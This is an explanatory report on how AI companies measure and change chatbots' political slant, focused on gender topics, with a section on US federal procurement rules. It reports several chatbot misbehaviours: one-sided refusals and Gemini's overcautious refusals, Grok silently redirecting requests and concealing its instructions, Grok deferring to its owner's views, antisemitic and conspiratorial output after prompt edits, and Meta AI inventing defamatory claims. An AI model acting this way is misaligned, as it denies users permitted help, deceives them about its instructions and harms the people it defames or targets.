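|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the user's view | 0 | 0.1 |
| Amplifying the user's emotion | 0.9 | 0 |
| Expressing a political opinion | 0.8 | 0 |
| One-sided coverage | 0.9 | 0 |
| Unjustified refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.02 |

Answer B gets 0.1 in the first row because it implicitly corrects the word "bigots". The test clearly separates these two answers. It would be worse at separating two versions of Answer B that differed only in whether they said "biological males" or "people assigned male at birth". The grader might count either phrase as one-sided, but none of the five faults is specifically about loaded terms.

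OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30 per cent less bias than its earlier models, and that strongly charged liberal prompts produced more biased answers than strongly charged conservative ones. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most people use ChatGPT for things like recipes, code and homework, where political bias can hardly arise.

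*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, an Ars Technica article, objected that the company never defines "bias" and is mostly trying to stop ChatGPT from behaving like a person with political opinions. The objection is partly fair. The five faults do amount to a working definition, but a chatbot could avoid all five and still choose authorities or facts that favour one side.

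AINews' *OpenAI Reports 30% Reduction in Political Bias with GPT-5* reports that OpenAI paired each prompt in its political bias test with a reference answer showing what neutrality should look like, so someone had to decide what a neutral answer was before the test could measure departures from it. "Culture & Identity" made up 16.8 per cent of the prompts, or about 85, according to AINews. Gender identity can be only part of that group, so the overall score could improve while answers on gender got worse.

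### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic published a paired-prompt test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. The tasks included essays, analysis and humour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures: even-handedness, meaning whether the two answers in a pair are equally engaged, detailed and well argued; how often answers acknowledge opposing perspectives; and how often the tested model refuses.

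The three measures can lead to different verdicts when one prompt in a pair asks for an essay arguing that transgender women should compete in women's events and the other asks for an essay arguing that they should not. The verdicts below are an interpretation of how the method would treat four possible results.

| Result | Even-handed? | Opposing views acknowledged | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
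| Two full essays, no objections in either | Yes | Neither essay | 0 of 2 |
| Two full essays, objections added only to the one against inclusion | Probably not | One essay | 0 of 2 |
| An essay for inclusion and a refusal to write the other | No | Neither | 1 of 2 |
| Two refusals | Probably yes | Neither | 2 of 2 |

The third row shows what four chatbots did in January 2024, and the fourth shows what Claude 2 did. Reporting refusals separately keeps a model from looking fair simply because it never answers.

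The scores for even-handedness, as reported by Fortune and The Decoder, were as follows.

| Model | Even-handed pairs (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 89 |
| Llama 4 | 66 |

Claude graded its own answers as well as its competitors', which is a conflict of interest, but it scored two competitors above itself. The small gaps between the top models matter less than the gap between them and Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the table only shows how models compared in late 2025.

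A model can also get a high overall score while handling gender topics badly. If five of the 150 topics concerned gender identity, a model could fail every pair on them and still score almost 97 per cent. A company that wanted to answer complaints about gender would need to publish results for those topics separately.

To check Claude's grading, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. This matters for gender because GPT-5 might pass a chatbot that treats two users differently by writing the essay for inclusion but answering the opposite request with a polite overview of the debate. Anthropic also could not set exactly the same threshold for both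 graders, because Claude's verdicts came from the probabilities it gave to possible next words, and OpenAI does not make those probabilities available for GPT-5.

The two companies' tests catch different faults. OpenAI's test would penalise Answer A even if the model gave an equally partisan answer to an angry conservative. Anthropic's might pass that pair because both users got the same treatment. OpenAI's test could easily miss a small difference in effort between two essays, because the grader reads them one at a time.

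### How users and outside auditors see the answers

A study published in May 2025 by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University used human judges instead of an AI model. About 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant. On 18 of the questions, they perceived it in nearly all the models' answers. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's.

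The most persuasive part of this result is that raters from both parties saw a slant. If only Republicans had seen one, their distrust of technology companies might explain it. But a perceived slant does not prove that an answer is inaccurate or unfair. Raters may call an answer left-leaning because the evidence on that question supports the left's position, or because of a single phrase. An answer that opens with "gender-affirming care" could put off a gender-critical rater before the first argument, and one that opens with "men who identify as women" could put off a transgender rater.

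The researchers also found that many models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance, and that more users trusted the results. This suggests that much of the slant is in tone and framing, which a company can change with a system prompt. The study came out before either company's test and covered older models, so it doesn't contradict the improvement OpenAI claimed later that year. OpenAI's AI-graded scores don't show whether users noticed the improvement.

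*SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, measured whether models follow their own developers' rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84 per cent on Anthropic's constitution at the time, which predates the January 2026 version. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent. OpenAI's models were better at presenting varied political opinions and avoiding judgemental refusals, but GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Such a model would probably write the sports post for either side, as the rules require, but might also write the version aimed at anxious mothers, which they forbid. This kind of audit doesn't assess the rules themselves, so a model could score 100 per cent by following slanted ones.

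### Youth gender medicine and the line between fact and value

Both companies want their chatbots to be balanced where people's values differ and accurate where the evidence is clear. Somebody has to decide which questions belong in which group, and that can be difficult, as it is with the medical treatment of transgender minors. Doctors may prescribe puberty blockers, which pause the physical changes of puberty, and later hormones such as oestrogen or testosterone.

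Health authorities and medical associations disagree about when to use puberty blockers. England's health service stopped routinely prescribing them to minors with gender dysphoria (distress over a mismatch between sex and gender identity) in March 2024. The Cass Review, published the following month, found the evidence for the treatment weak. Sweden and Finland had already become more restrictive. In the United States, the Endocrine Society supports access to the treatment, as does the American Academy of Pediatrics, which reaffirmed its support in 2023 while commissioning a review of the evidence. A 2025 report from the federal health department was more cautious.

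A full answer to a question such as "Is gender-affirming care for teenagers safe and effective?" contains several kinds of claim, even though the question sounds factual.

| Claim | Could evidence settle it? | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Puberty blockers pause puberty | Yes, and it has | Very little |
| Treatment improves young people's mental health | In principle, but the studies are weak | How much confidence those studies justify |
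| Doctors should offer treatment while the evidence is uncertain | Only in part | How to weigh the risks of treating against those of waiting |
| Families should be free to choose it | No | A teenager's autonomy and the state's duty to protect minors |

Sorting the claims this way removes some of the difficulty. A chatbot can state the first as fact and present the last as a dispute over values. The second is a factual question with an uncertain answer, so an accurate reply describes the uncertainty. Anthropic's category of ambiguous evidence fits this question well. OpenAI's instruction to emphasise the best-supported position also works if the model treats "we don't know how large the benefit is" as a position.

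The third claim can't be neatly separated into fact and value. Supporters of access point out that doctors often treat children on the basis of weak evidence, and that puberty progresses while doctors wait for better studies. Critics answer that doctors should be more cautious about weak evidence when a treatment may affect fertility and the patient is a minor. Each side's conclusion depends on a judgement about which mistake would be worse. A medical body has already made that judgement when it issues a recommendation, so a chatbot that reports "doctors recommend it" as a fact also passes on the value judgement.

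A model can cite reliable sources and still present a disputed view as settled science. OpenAI's sample paragraph on conversion therapy appeals to "major medical bodies", which is safe because those bodies broadly agree on that subject. If a model learned to make the same appeal on youth gender medicine, it would present the American Academy of Pediatrics' view to an American reader as settled. A model that learned to defer to national health authorities would make the opposite mistake by presenting the English or Swedish view as settled.

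Ranking sources by method is better than counting organisations, since one body may have commissioned a systematic review while ten others signed a statement. People on either side can also check whether a review searched the whole literature and graded the studies consistently. Ranking by method favours the finding that the evidence is uncertain, but it does not determine what a clinic should do about that uncertainty.

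OpenAI's August 2026 change on unsupported premises raises the same problem. One user might ask why politicians ban care that has been proved to save lives, and another might ask why doctors give children drugs that have been proved to harm them. Both users claim more certainty than the studies support, so an even-handed model would correct both. If the model corrected only one, neither user could detect the bias, because each sees only their own conversation. Anthropic's paired method could detect it if the grader checked which premises the model challenged.

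OpenAI's Spec does not allow localisation in ChatGPT to override the rule on objectivity, except to comply with the law. A parent in Manchester and a parent in Boston should therefore get the same account of the evidence. They still need different practical information, because their doctors are allowed to offer different treatments. A chatbot that put the local rules first could easily leave each parent thinking that the local position was the scientific one.

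## How xAI and Meta responded to complaints of left-wing bias

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote rules against political bias in either direction. xAI and Meta both said that AI models lean left and set out to change their own.

A company responding to complaints of left-wing bias can change two things independently. It can make its chatbot refuse fewer requests, so that it now writes a post against transgender women in women's sport that it would previously have refused. It can also change the viewpoint the chatbot expresses when nobody has asked for a particular side. For example, a chatbot that used to describe many genders might now describe two.

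### What xAI tells Grok and its raters

Elon Musk launched Grok in November 2023 as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning, according to PolitiFact. The first version disappointed him on gender and identity. Transgender Map, an activist site, lists a PinkNews headline from that December: "Elon Musk's AI chatbot is proving him wrong about trans people".

Companies can change such answers through the people who rate them. According to a Business Insider investigation reported by CBS News, xAI told these workers, whom it calls "AI tutors", to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". xAI wrote in its documents that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, but also that it should not claim both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that reviewers had to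 challenge answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

The two rules about bias can conflict. Suppose a tutor is rating two drafts about transgender athletes, one giving both sides and one giving only the case for restrictions. The first rule favors the balanced draft, but the second favors the one-sided draft if the tutor thinks the case for inclusion has no merit. The outcome depends on the tutor's own assumptions about gender, or on those in xAI's more detailed guidance. Ratings also shape the model's weights, so their influence would remain even if xAI deleted the entire system prompt.

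Grok's system prompts are easier to examine. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly posted them on GitHub, including the text it adds for developers who use Grok through its API. Anthropic published only the prompts for its own apps, and OpenAI, Google and Meta published none for their leading models. xAI began publishing its prompts after two embarrassing edits, described below.

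According to The Decoder, xAI's July 2025 prompt for Grok 4 included an instruction to find a "distribution of sources representing all parties and stakeholders" on contentious topics. xAI also warned Grok that media sources may be biased, and allowed it to make politically incorrect statements if they were well supported. For a question about puberty blockers, the instruction on sources would lead Grok to include medical bodies, transgender groups and gender-critical campaigners, though the warning about bias gives it a reason to discount some of them.

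An unofficial copy of the prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), allows Grok to ignore a user's restriction if a political question forces a partisan response, and to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. It also tells Grok not to mention its instructions unless the user asks. Read literally, these lines would let Grok redirect a request for a sports post by writing a neutral account without explaining why. In practice, Grok 4 accepted all forty requests for posts that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues made a few weeks later, though they used the API, where the app's prompt may not have applied.

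xAI blamed a run of antisemitic posts on a line telling Grok not to fear offending people "who are politically correct", but Willison, a programmer who follows chatbot prompts closely, noticed that the line was missing from xAI's published prompt history. Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the prompts for its chat products. Either xAI had stopped maintaining its archive by then or Willison did not count it, so the institute's praise from November 2025 may be out of date.

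### How edits to the prompt changed Grok's answers

The table lists four edits from 2025 and what Grok wrote afterwards. The July entries come from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

| Date | Change to Grok's instructions | Answers reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| February | An employee told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | It briefly left out unflattering mentions of both men |
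| 14 May | An employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa | It made claims about violence against white South Africans |
| 6 July | xAI told it to be "politically incorrect" | It associated the left with more political violence since 2016, a question it had dodged under the May prompt |
| 11 July | xAI told it not to trust sources like the mainstream media blindly | It said there were only two genders, having called the number "potentially infinite" on 8 July |

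xAI said that nobody had authorised the May edit, and restored the earlier prompt, according to The Decoder (2025). The February edit was also quickly undone. When Fortune (2025) put the question to Grok that month, it answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation".

The July edits were company policy. After the first, which permitted politically incorrect answers, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI withdrew the permission, then restored it on 15 July.

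The new instruction was about journalism, but Grok's answer about gender also changed, probably because the earlier answer relied on sources Grok was now instructed to doubt. Neither answer explained that the word has two meanings. There is no fixed limit on the number of genders if the word means identity, while most people count two if it means biological sex. Grok's new answer dismissed the idea of infinitely many genders as "subjective fluff", so the edit replaced one side's definition with the other's.

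Grok's answer on the number of genders was not typical, because it moved right while many of its answers on related subjects moved left. The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the different prompts xAI had used. The questions stayed the same, which makes this better evidence than a collection of old screenshots. According to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), more than half the answers had moved right by 11 July, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

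"Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. A company that builds a help desk on Grok might therefore get different answers about gender than a user on X. The Decoder concludes that the slant of the public version was a deliberate editorial choice. That is a fair conclusion about the July edits, but the edits xAI attributed to individual employees look more like poor control over who can change the prompt.

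Musk's own reactions also influenced Grok's answers. WUSF (2025) recounts that Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and that Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, a concern he promotes. Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering, although no published instruction told it to. xAI explained that, when asked for its opinion, the model looked for what its maker had said. Willison (2025) reported that the company then added a line requiring "independent analysis". On transgender subjects, a search for Musk's opinions would find strong views, such as his claim that the word "cisgender" is a "heterosexual slur".

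### The grok-4-fast retest

xAI's response to SpeechMap, the project that asks models to write contentious material, shows a company changing refusals alone. Grok models usually completed more than 90 per cent of the requests, but grok-4-fast managed only about 78 per cent. After SpeechMap published this, somebody at xAI asked for a retest. The company had edited the prompt it injects ahead of developers' requests.

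| Version | Before (per cent completed) | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.5 | 94.1 |
| Non-reasoning | 77.9 | 97.9 |

The share of requests that the reasoning version refused or evaded fell from 22.5 to 5.9 per cent, a drop of about three-quarters. The other version's share fell by about nine-tenths. SpeechMap counted this as its first major success because it had measured a change for the worse and a large developer had corrected it.

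The retest is good evidence that a few lines of text can cause much of what looks like a model's reluctance. It does not measure Grok's own viewpoint, because a post written at a user's request expresses the user's position. A model could write posts for both sides of the sports dispute and still answer a neutral question in one side's terms.

In March 2026 an xAI spokesperson called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence" (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). But without step-by-step reasoning, it completed only 62.6 per cent of SpeechMap's requests, a smaller share than grok-4-fast had completed before its repair. Conservative users who wanted help writing their own arguments could have been worse off with the model xAI advertised to them.

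The examples Musk and others shared on social media were about the chatbots' viewpoints. In one that Musk posted, Grok answered "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land, while ChatGPT and Claude answered "yes". In another post, Grok answered "yes" and ChatGPT "no" when asked whether Trump was right to authorise the strike on Iran. ChatGPT also took positions, so Musk's supporters have a point about his competitors. But under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should not take a stance on a disputed moral question, and taking the opposite stance does not fix that problem. None of these examples concerned gender, so they do not show whether Grok still gives its answer of 11 July 2025.

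Studies differ on Grok's overall political leaning. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia* cites one that put 2,500 political questions to four models and found Grok the nearest to neutral, though still left of centre. In the Stanford and Dartmouth study, American raters judged Grok 3 to be strongly left-leaning. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites another test, which found Grok to be the only right-leaning model of eight. The researchers used different versions of Grok, different questions and different ways of accessing it. xAI can also rewrite Grok's prompt twice in a week, so findings about Grok need to include the date and version tested.

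### Grokipedia on gender

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. According to Fortune (2025), Musk said that Grok examines a source such as a Wikipedia page, decides what is true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrites it. Fortune also cites work by the conservative-leaning Manhattan Institute, which found that Wikipedia tended to write about prominent left-leaning American politicians more positively than right-leaning ones.

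Musk's method is better suited to correcting a wrong date than to settling a disputed definition. Grokipedia's article on gender opened by defining it as "the binary classification of humans as male or female based on biological sex", while Wikipedia's article opened by describing a range of social, psychological and cultural aspects. The Patriot Post (2025), a conservative site, considered this contrast probably the starkest exposure of Wikipedia's left-wing bias. A gender-critical reader could reasonably find Wikipedia's opening partisan, but Grokipedia's is partisan in the other direction, because its definition excludes what transgender people mean by the word.

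LGBTQ outlets attacked the entries on transgender people. Gay Sonoma (2025) described a section titled "Human Sexual Dimorphism and Immutability", which defined people by whether their bodies produce sperm or eggs and, in the outlet's view, did not account for intersex people. A search for "gender-affirming care" led to a page called "Transgender Health Care", which discussed "rapid-onset gender dysphoria", the hypothesis that some teenagers come to identify as transgender suddenly, under the influence of friends or the internet. The first evidence for it came from a survey of parents, not teenagers. Gay Sonoma calls the theory debunked. An encyclopedia can describe it but should tell readers how weak that evidence is.

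PinkNews' *Grokipedia's 'transgender' page is an absolute dumpster fire* (2025) objected that the entry used England's Cass Review to cast doubt on innate gender identity, and that it suggested transgender people had no place in queer movements before the 1990s. A second PinkNews article, *The wildest statements made by Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia'* (2025), covered Grokipedia's treatment of "cisgender". Grokipedia said that "some critics" think the word makes normality sound like an illness, and cited New Discourses, a website founded by the activist James Lindsay. Attribution is usually a good way to handle a disputed opinion, but "some critics" hides that the source is an activist.

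These descriptions are of Grokipedia's first version. The wording on gender may well have changed in the next version, since the average article in the sample that Vlahos and colleagues checked shrank from about 15,500 words to 6,500. Readers can do little about whatever remains, because Grokipedia has not reviewed users' edits since about April 2026, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026). Grokipedia also influences people who don't read it, since AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March.

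Vlahos and colleagues provide the best measurement that bears on LGBTQ subjects, though it concerns politicians. They collected 1,394 pairs of articles in March 2026 and had four AI models rate each article from −2 (strongly biased against its subject) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). They then compared the ratings with experts' scores for each politician's party. When a party was one standard deviation more supportive of LGBT equality than average, with its other positions held equal, its politicians' ratings were 0.077 higher on Wikipedia and 0.095 lower on Grokipedia:

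gap between the encyclopedias = 0.077 − (−0.095) = 0.172

That is less than a fifth of one step on the scale, too small for a reader to notice in a single biography. Wikipedia did treat politicians from pro-LGBT parties more favourably, as conservatives complain, but Grokipedia leaned the other way by slightly more. The judges were AI models, most of which have a record of leaning left. But one of them was Grok, and it also rated Grokipedia as further from neutral than Wikipedia on average (0.42 against 0.38).

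Koch and Posztos found a different pattern in November 2026. They used a classifier to estimate how conservative the author of each biography seemed. Among 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, this estimate rose with the politician's own conservatism about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Biographies of the most conservative politicians sounded more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, and biographies of the most liberal politicians sounded more liberal. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of the politician's supporters.

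The two studies are compatible, because an article can adopt a politician's vocabulary and still judge the politician harshly. They also used different samples, one international and one American. If Grok does adopt the language of a politician's supporters, its biographies would be a poor guide to how it writes a page such as "Gender", because that subject has no single set of supporters.

### Meta's figures for Llama 4

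When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics. It blamed the training data available on the internet and said it wanted Llama to articulate both sides. Gizmodo pointed out that Meta had not disclosed its own training data.

Meta said the refusal rate on debated topics had fallen from 7 per cent in Llama 3.3 to below 2 per cent in Llama 4, according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025). Meta also said that unequal refusals had fallen below 1 per cent, and that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Grok, interest.co.nz reported.

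Meta reported the overall refusal rate separately from unequal refusals, which matters because a model can refuse fewer requests without becoming fairer. In a test with 500 pairs of opposing requests, a model that refuses 7 per cent of the 1,000 requests turns down 70, and one that refuses 2 per cent turns down 20. All 20 could be from the same side. The figure for unequal refusals measures that imbalance, but it does not cover cases where a model writes both essays and makes one more thorough.

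Llama 4 agreed to write nearly all the posts that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues requested, which supports Meta's claim about refusals. But it came last for even-handedness in Anthropic's paired-prompt test. Neither result covers gender alone, so we can't tell which side of the sports dispute Llama 4 argued better.

Meta's account of the problem was also too simple. Axios cited 2023 research from the University of Washington and two other universities in which an earlier Llama model gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers of the models tested and ChatGPT gave the most left-leaning. In *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right*, 404 Media objected that Meta had singled out left-wing bias when far more research documents discrimination by race, gender and nationality.

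Other critics questioned Meta's motive or its goal. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the change an "ideological play" for the Trump administration's favour. Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI did not see why Meta would boast about refusing less, since a usable model has to refuse some requests. Dodge is right that a low refusal rate is not good in itself, because the rate falls whether a model agrees to write abuse of transgender people or a civil argument about eligibility.

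Llama 4's release figures are weak evidence about the models Meta offers today. The Oversight Board's July 2026 evaluation included a Meta model, but it tested criticism of governments, which does not show how the model writes about gender. When the Future of Life Institute compared the companies, outsiders could read Grok's instructions but not Meta's. A new paired test on transgender subjects would be more useful.

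### The settlement with Robby Starbuck

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025. He alleged that Meta AI had repeatedly and falsely said he took part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, according to Duffy's *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. GCN's *Meta AI appoints right-wing influencer Robby Starbuck as bias advisor* puts the claim at $5 million.

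The two sides settled later that year. Under the agreement, Starbuck became a consultant to Meta's Product Policy team to reduce political bias and "hallucinations", or invented information, Fox Business reported in *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. He and Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the agreement in a joint statement.

The LGBTQ press saw the appointment as political, as in Wells's *Meta hires anti-LGBTQ+, right wing campaigner Robby Starbuck*. Starbuck had a strong complaint about invented facts, because a chatbot that accuses a named person of joining a riot can ruin that person's reputation. That experience qualifies him to talk about hallucinations, but it has much less to do with whether a model's account of gender is fair, a subject on which he is a party to the dispute. An adviser with strong views can still find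 faults that a company's own staff miss, but a fair process would give critics from the other side the same access.

Meta published Llama 4's release figures before the settlement, so the appointment can't explain them. Showing that Starbuck had any effect on gender answers would require comparing models from before and after he began work.

### Correcting a slant or adding one

xAI and Meta have a reasonable case that there was something to correct. Republican and Democratic raters alike saw a left-leaning slant in most of the models that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall studied. Four chatbots in January 2024 would write for only one side of the dispute over transgender athletes. If a model learned that habit from its training text or its raters, a company that leaves it alone has still made a choice.

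The companies also argue that adults can decide for themselves what to read and write. This is a good argument against refusing requests, because someone who asks for a one-sided post knows what they are getting. But it does not justify changing the default answer, because a user who asks how many genders there are has not chosen xAI's definition and may not know that xAI rewrote the chatbot's instructions that week.

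Critics who say that one slant has replaced another therefore have stronger evidence in Grok's July 2025 answers and Grokipedia's opening line on gender than in the grok-4-fast retest. The Times' results also complicate their case, because many of Grok's answers on social issues moved left under the same prompt.

In its complaint about Llama 4, GLAAD objects to giving two sides equal standing on a question where the major medical organisations agree, rather than to refusals or a model arguing the conservative side. GLAAD had noticed the model referring to conversion therapy in some answers, and a spokesperson told Axios that "both-sidesism" that equates junk science with established research legitimises "harmful falsehoods".

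xAI's guidance to its tutors contains almost the same principle, that Grok should not claim both sides have merit when they do not. GLAAD and xAI both reject false balance, then, and disagree about which questions are settled. On conversion therapy, GLAAD has the medical bodies behind it. On puberty blockers for minors, England's health service and the American Academy of Pediatrics have reached different conclusions, so a model that reports both positions is describing the state of medical opinion accurately. A rater who marked that answer down as false balance would be making the model less accurate, whichever side the rater was on.

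## Google's Gemini and the US order against "woke AI"

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced the examples that critics of "woke AI" still cite. Google had just added an image generator to the Gemini app, and users found that it changed the race or sex of historical figures. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the inaccurate pictures included Nazis, American Founding Fathers and nineteenth-century US senators. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that Gemini also often left out white people or refused to show them. In text answers that users shared at about the same time, Gemini would not endorse misgendering a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

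Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people on 22 February. The next day, a senior vice-president gave two causes for the feature's errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity, but it had not made an exception for requests where a range makes no sense, such as people in a particular historical setting. As a result, Gemini altered pictures without telling the user. Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended, so it treated harmless requests as sensitive and refused them.

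Google promised extensive testing before it turned the feature back on, and began restoring pictures of people that August, starting with paying users. Raghavan discussed only images in the post, so he didn't explain the misgendering answers. A missing exception could account for those too, if Google had trained Gemini to avoid misgendering without considering cases where avoiding it would lead to something much worse, but Google did not confirm that.

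### What the nuclear question can reveal

Asking a chatbot whether it is acceptable to misgender someone to prevent a nuclear war is useful because it forces the model to rank two considerations that almost never conflict. A model that weighs harms should answer yes at once, and OpenAI's Model Spec gives "Yes" as the correct answer. A model that keeps answering no is apparently treating the rule against misgendering as absolute.

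Gemini's answer doesn't prove that it has a special rule for gender. It might have answered no to any question about whether it is acceptable to mistreat someone for a good cause, because its training rewarded disapproval of mistreatment. A tester could check by asking whether it is acceptable to lie or insult a Christian to prevent the same war. If the model answered yes to those questions and no only to misgendering, its rule on gender would be unusually strict. The tester could also ask whether someone who believes that sex is fixed should call a transgender woman "she" to prevent the war. A model that answered yes to this but no to misgendering would let preventing a war override one side's moral objections but not the other's.

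The answer is also weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary requests, because a developer can correct it with a few training examples without changing anything else the model writes about transgender people.

### Executive Order 14319

President Donald Trump signed an order about AI bias on 23 July 2025. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said that day, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The order, published by the White House as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies only to large language models that federal agencies buy. In it, Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

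The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most destructive ideologies that developers build into AI, and says it includes the "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Many transgender people dislike the word "transgenderism" because it makes being transgender sound like a doctrine. The order doesn't define the word, which could apply only to a model that insists gender identity should override sex, or also to one that just calls a transgender woman "she".

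Trump then gave three examples without naming a company. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, and another had refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements. Another had answered that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order defines a large language model as one that generates "natural-language responses", so only the misgendering answer clearly falls within its scope.

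In the order, Trump blames the altered pictures on training that put DEI ahead of accuracy, while Raghavan wrote that Google never wanted inaccurate historical images. Both accept that Google deliberately tuned the model for diversity, but they disagree about whether the company knowingly gave up accuracy to do so.

Agencies may buy only models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

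The duty to acknowledge uncertainty fits the evidence on youth gender medicine well. Neither principle settles "What is a woman?", because an official who thinks the word refers to sex will see the biological definition as truthful, while one who thinks it has two meanings will see giving only that definition as partisan.

Developers also must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A user who asks for a post supporting transgender athletes has prompted the judgment, so the model may write the post. A judgment is readily accessible if the user can easily find it, for example in a published system prompt. Trump told his budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and to avoid demanding model weights where feasible.

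A developer could therefore keep an opinionated rule about gender if users could readily see it, which makes the order partly a disclosure requirement. The word "intentionally" also limits the order, because a developer does not choose a slant that a model absorbs from its training text. But the disclosure exception applies only to encoded judgments, so an agency could still argue that a fully disclosed rule manipulates responses in favour of a dogma.

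### What agencies have to ask vendors

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies spend money, issued its instructions on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by OMB director Vought (2025), restates the neutrality principle almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI" and does not mention transgenderism. An official who works only from the memo has a rule against dogmas of every kind, which could apply to a gender-critical slant as easily as to a slant towards transgender people. But the memo does not replace the order, so officials can still use the order's longer list of suspect ideas.

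Agencies must request at least four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the product
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

Large developers already publish most of this. An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use requires it, and Vought suggests that this may apply to chatbots serving the public. The enhanced list includes system prompts, particularly instructions for subjects where information is contradictory or open to interpretation. It also includes the types of output that filters restrict, the results of bias tests such as paired prompts, and any changes made by a reseller. A vendor may also have to disclose changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules.

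Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement procedures. New contracts must include terms on the principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add these terms to existing contracts, at the latest before extending those contracts. The terms must be "material" to eligibility and payment, so an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. Under the order, the vendor then pays for removing the model.

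The requirements don't apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them there. Agencies don't have to apply them to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, but should check such models before use. A contractor that uses a chatbot for its own paperwork is exempt. Agencies need to use the guidance for image generators, the subject of the order's first two examples, only where practicable. The order has no expiry date, but the memo expires after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless OMB extends it.

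### From principles to contract clauses

The Department of Energy issued its instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 8 May 2026, almost two months after the deadline. They include a clause for contracts in which AI is a main part of the purchase. They do not yet cover the department's management and operating contracts, such as those for running its national laboratories.

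Under the clause, a system's default responses must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The contractor must test for ideological bias and confirm every year that the system still complies. It must also give advance notice of changes to content moderation likely to affect neutrality, and fix, at its own expense, any bias the department identifies. If it doesn't, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract.

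The clause that contractors sign is stricter than the order in one respect, because it omits the order's exception for "readily accessible" judgments. The department includes that exception when it defines the principles. Under the clause, a developer could publish its rule on gender in full and still break the requirement for a neutral default.

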